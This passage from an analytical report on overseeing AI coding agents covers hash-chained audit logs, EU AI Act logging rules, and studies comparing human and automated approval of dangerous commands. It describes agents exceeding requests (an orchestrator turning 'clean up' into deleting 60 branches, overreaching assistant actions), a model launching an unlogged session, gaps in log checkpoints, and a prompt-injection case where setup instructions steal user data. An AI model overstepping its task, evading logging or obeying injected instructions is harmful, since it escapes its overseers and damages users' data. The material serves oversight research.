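The symbol ‖ means the two pieces are joined end to end. Suppose someone changes entry 1 of the billing log to "Delete all old branches in all twelve repositories", so that the developer appears to have ordered the deletions. This changes h₁, and therefore every code up to h₅. Anyone who kept the original h₅ can recompute the chain and find that the new h₅ doesn't match.

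That outside copy is essential because a person who controls the whole log could change entry 1 and then recompute all five codes. Mandato, the proxy that checks agents' permissions, therefore regularly combines the codes for a batch of entries into one checkpoint, which an outside service timestamps. Each log entry includes the call, the mandates that applied, the decision, and the result of each condition, so an auditor can see why the proxy allowed a deletion.

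Racioppi concedes that an operator could still remove entries before the next checkpoint. If Mandato made a checkpoint every hour, the 60 deletions, which take about two and a half minutes, would probably all fall between two checkpoints. The operator might have most of an hour to remove their entries from the log. More frequent checkpoints would shorten that period but cost more.

Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A signature lets an outsider check a record without trusting the system that produced it. In their tests, checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, the 360 tool calls in the branch clean-up would take about three seconds longer in total, so delay is a weak reason to leave a log unprotected.

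If the harness wrongly records the orchestrator's instruction as the developer's, neither a hash chain nor a signature will correct the error. The chain also can't show that the log is complete, because an event that was never logged has no code in the chain. Racioppi relies on the proxy for completeness, since the servers behind it accept connections only from it. That wouldn't cover a `git push` typed in a shell unless the Git server also accepted connections only from the proxy.

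### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, track its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a system of several agents isn't traceable without parent identifiers, but the article mentions neither these identifiers nor the author of an instruction. It also doesn't require hash chains, and Racioppi's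 view that a log's integrity and completeness must be demonstrable is an interpretation of the article.

The article takes effect on the same delayed dates as the rules on human oversight and, like them, wouldn't normally apply to the branch clean-up. Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company that used Claude Code inside a high-risk system and relied on its transcripts would have to extend the default storage period of 30 days.

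### Missing sessions, large logs and private data

When OpenAI's model started a second Codex session by typing a command, the first session's log could have recorded the command without recording what the new session did. The new session might keep its own log, but without a parent identifier showing which session started it, nobody could reliably connect the two logs.

Bills can reveal some of these sessions. Acharya suggests comparing the calls in a company's log with its providers' bills, because a charge that matches no logged call may come from an unrecorded one. In the simulation, this method estimated the share of unrecorded spending to within 0.24 percentage points. On a monthly bill of $100,000, however, that error would be $240, enough to hide a short session. A bill also combines charges by service and period, so it could show that something ran but not who started it.

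Large workflows can produce more records than some tools accept. Solozobov reports that LangSmith, a commercial tracing service, limits a trace to 25,000 runs, its term for single operations such as a model call. If a Claude Code workflow used its maximum of 1,000 agents and each made 30 tool calls, the 30,000 tool calls alone would exceed that limit.

Privacy rules may also remove the most useful part of the record. An instruction to a sub-agent can contain a customer's name or a password, which is a good reason for OpenTelemetry to leave the text out by default. But someone who has only the agents' names and times can't see that "clean up" became "delete". Mandato can store a hash instead of a sensitive value, so that anyone who has the original can later prove that it matches. This works better for account numbers than for instructions, because an investigator usually needs to read the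 instruction, and the hash doesn't help if nobody kept the text. Storing the full text under restricted access for a fixed time seems a better compromise.

Someone also has to read a record, however complete, to learn what happened. The developer's computer could log all 60 deletions while the developer was at lunch, without the developer knowing about them. Reid and colleagues warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene", and adding more detail to a log could make that worse unless the software also helps people find what matters.

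### How to test whether people can use the record

Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of actions for which a log gives the full chain of responsibility and the share of rules that someone can check from the log alone. These measures would be a good start, but they cover only the log. To find out whether people can use it, researchers would have to give it to reviewers who had no part in the work.

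Researchers could stage runs in which they know who ordered each harmful action. In some runs, the user would ask for it. In others, the orchestrator would misread the request, or a planted instruction would mislead a sub-agent. The researchers would then remove the parent identifiers from some logs and alter or delete entries in others. Each reviewer would have a fixed time to say whose words led to the action, who approved it and what permissions the agent had. "Cannot tell" should count as correct when the log lacks the answer, because confidently blaming the wrong person does more harm than admitting to not knowing.

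A second group of reviewers should get only the orchestrator's summary. If 70% of answers were right with the summary and 90% with the full log, a study would need about 60 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more answers if each reviewer gave several. If the full log made no difference, better record-keeping alone would be unlikely to help people work out who ordered what. If the log helped only reviewers who had a whole day, companies could use it to investigate a deletion afterwards but not to prevent one during a run.

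## Whether people or models catch more dangerous actions

A record can show afterwards who caused a deletion, but a person or model must refuse the action in time to prevent it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published figures comparing how well people and its automated reviewer catch dangerous actions.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

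The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
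| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the model could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). Having a person answer every prompt would have stopped six more commands than the model alone, or about one more in every 175 sessions.

The testers were also less likely to catch the dangerous commands that the model missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it wrongly allowed. If the testers and the model had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, and chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both. A person and a model can therefore miss the same dangers, much as two models can.

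The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In the branch clean-up, the last ten of the 60 prompts would come after that point. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random. Boredom still seems the most likely explanation for the drop.

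### Reasons to discount the result

Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. Its article also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell how closely those commands resembled the ones the reviewer's rules already describe.

The testers had little reason to be careful because nothing in the test environment belonged to them, and someone who assumed the machine was disposable could reasonably approve a destructive command. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, so the test could understate or overstate how careful people usually are. To match auto mode, people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

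The published results also leave out how many harmless prompts each side refused. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, but that test used different actions and an older version of auto mode.

The testers also had to recognise only commands whose danger was clear from the command itself. Deleting `payments-rewrite` looks dangerous only to someone who knows the project, and none of the testers knew the code they were shown that well.

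In its March account of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August test doesn't contradict this, because it compared the reviewer with people responding to approval prompts as they usually do, but it suggests that people this careful are rare.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. In his example, an outside software package comes with instructions to download model files before running the tests, and the download program steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop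 it. A person reading the prompt would probably approve it too. He has decided to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is the argument for setting limits beforehand.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's March account. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, but if one prompt in 200 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Real users refuse 3%, and the approval rate doesn't measure whether they refuse the right ones. The rise could mean less careful users, safer requests or a different sample.

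*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, supports part of Anthropic's reading. It warns that people may keep giving approval out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that software should not interpret repeated approval as growing trust.

The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans that users catch. People also reject plans because they prefer another design, and changing a plan is easy at that stage.

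Manual approval can't catch a dangerous action that the user has already allowed to run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad, such as one allowing any Python script. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

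Incident reports show the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some apparent carelessness by users may therefore be the result of badly designed prompts.

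### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

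At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 did serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the rate would be 63 ÷ 1,000 = 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious, the rate would be 63 ÷ 2,625 = 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, but the rates would match Anthropic's. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged, or what share of all sessions that was.

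Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers who took that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual sessions, but people may also have picked auto mode for long, ambitious jobs with more chances to go wrong. The grading model might also have overlooked the same harms as the reviewer, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison is consistent with the controlled test but adds only a little to it.

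Another figure from the same article is even weaker evidence. At the payroll company Gusto, the reviewer refuses at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic calls evidence that it is doing real work. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of a mistaken refusal.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Some people stop approving steps and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's February study cites interruption rates as evidence of this shift, with experienced users interrupting about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption.

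Neither percentage is a catch rate, because nobody counted the dangerous actions in those turns. Users would also have little time to catch one, since the median turn lasts around 45 seconds and someone who looks away briefly may miss all of it.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less may have gone wrong, or people may have been watching less closely, and a count of interventions can't show which. To find out, researchers would have to plant a dangerous action in a session that runs without prompts and see whether the user stops it in time.

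### Studies from outside Anthropic

Developers report similar habits in their own work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%).

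Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that chance could explain). Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way.

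The survey partly addresses the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake. But it can't show what share of dangerous actions people catch, because it relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour and because approving a harmless command without close review does no damage.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes on GitHub. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same repositories. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, but they did not measure the code's quality, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Even in the latest tenth, the approval rate was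 far below 97%.

People did far better in an experiment with simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

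One group of participants decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 screened the actions first and passed on ten, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest. A harness that refused all ten would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 actions that the task required.

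A third group set its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group did worst and blocked about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This weakens the case for relying on ordinary users to set firm limits in advance.

Several differences could explain why the first group caught 59.6% and Anthropic's testers 13.6%. Yan's participants answered 18 plain-language prompts in a little over two minutes on average, while Anthropic's testers checked commands in coding sessions that could run past 50 prompts. The actions also differed. Most of Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many people would consider helpful. Without that item, the first group blocked 68%. Fewer and clearer prompts may well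 help, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related argument using a model of a reviewer who gets tired. It compares a guard that sends the reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and assumes that each routine request leaves the reviewer with less attention for dangerous ones. The results come from calculations rather than tests with people.

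A model's catch rate can change just as much from one test to another. On a set of dangerous file tasks in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmful commands. It also wrongly blocked 3.9% of the matching harmless tasks. CAPER, a rival system the paper proposes, blocked 62.7% of the harmful commands and 2.0% of the harmless tasks. Because the paper proposes a rival system and its test setup may not match the product people use, 3.9% is no better a general estimate than Anthropic's 89%. One likely reason for the gap is that the commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous, while the harm from a file command can depend on what is in the folder.

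### An experiment on launches

All these figures concern single actions or finished code. Anthropic's reviewer also checks when an agent launches another agent, but nobody seems to have published how often people or models catch a bad launch.

Judging a launch is a different task because the reviewer has to compare the developer's request with the orchestrator's instruction and notice what the orchestrator added or left out. For example, "Delete all stale remote branches" is a good instruction if the developer asked for that. The existing data support opposite guesses about how well people would do. A launch request is a short text in plain language, like a plan, and users reject 39% of plans. But twelve nearly identical requests may arrive in a row, as commands do, and users refuse only 3% of commands.

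To test this, researchers could recruit developers and have them work in a repository for a few days, so that they learn things about it that aren't in any file. Each developer would write a request and a private list of what it permits and forbids. The list would determine which launches are faulty before anyone reviews them. The developer would then review 40 launch requests over several sessions. In one of them, chosen at random, the researchers would widen the task, drop a limit or add a permission. Faults should be rare, because people who see one every few minutes will be more alert than usual.

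One group of people would see only the instruction to the sub-agent, and another would see it next to the original request, with the additions marked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a useful pattern for this comparison. In that study, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four prompt designs, two of which arranged the same facts differently. An automated reviewer would judge the same launches, and a third group would judge only those it flagged.

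The researchers should count both the faulty launches each reviewer lets through and the faithful ones it refuses. Each person sees only one fault, so if people caught 20% of the faulty launches with the plain prompt and 35% with the marked one, the study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The approved launches should then run in a copy of the repository, with the usual checks on each action. If those checks stop nearly every harmful deletion, asking people about launches takes up their attention for little benefit. If many deletions get through because the sub-agent's session contains what looks like a user's order to delete, it is better to ask at launch. A last group could watch the same runs with a stop button but no prompts, which would provide the missing catch rate for interruptions and allow comparison with the other methods.
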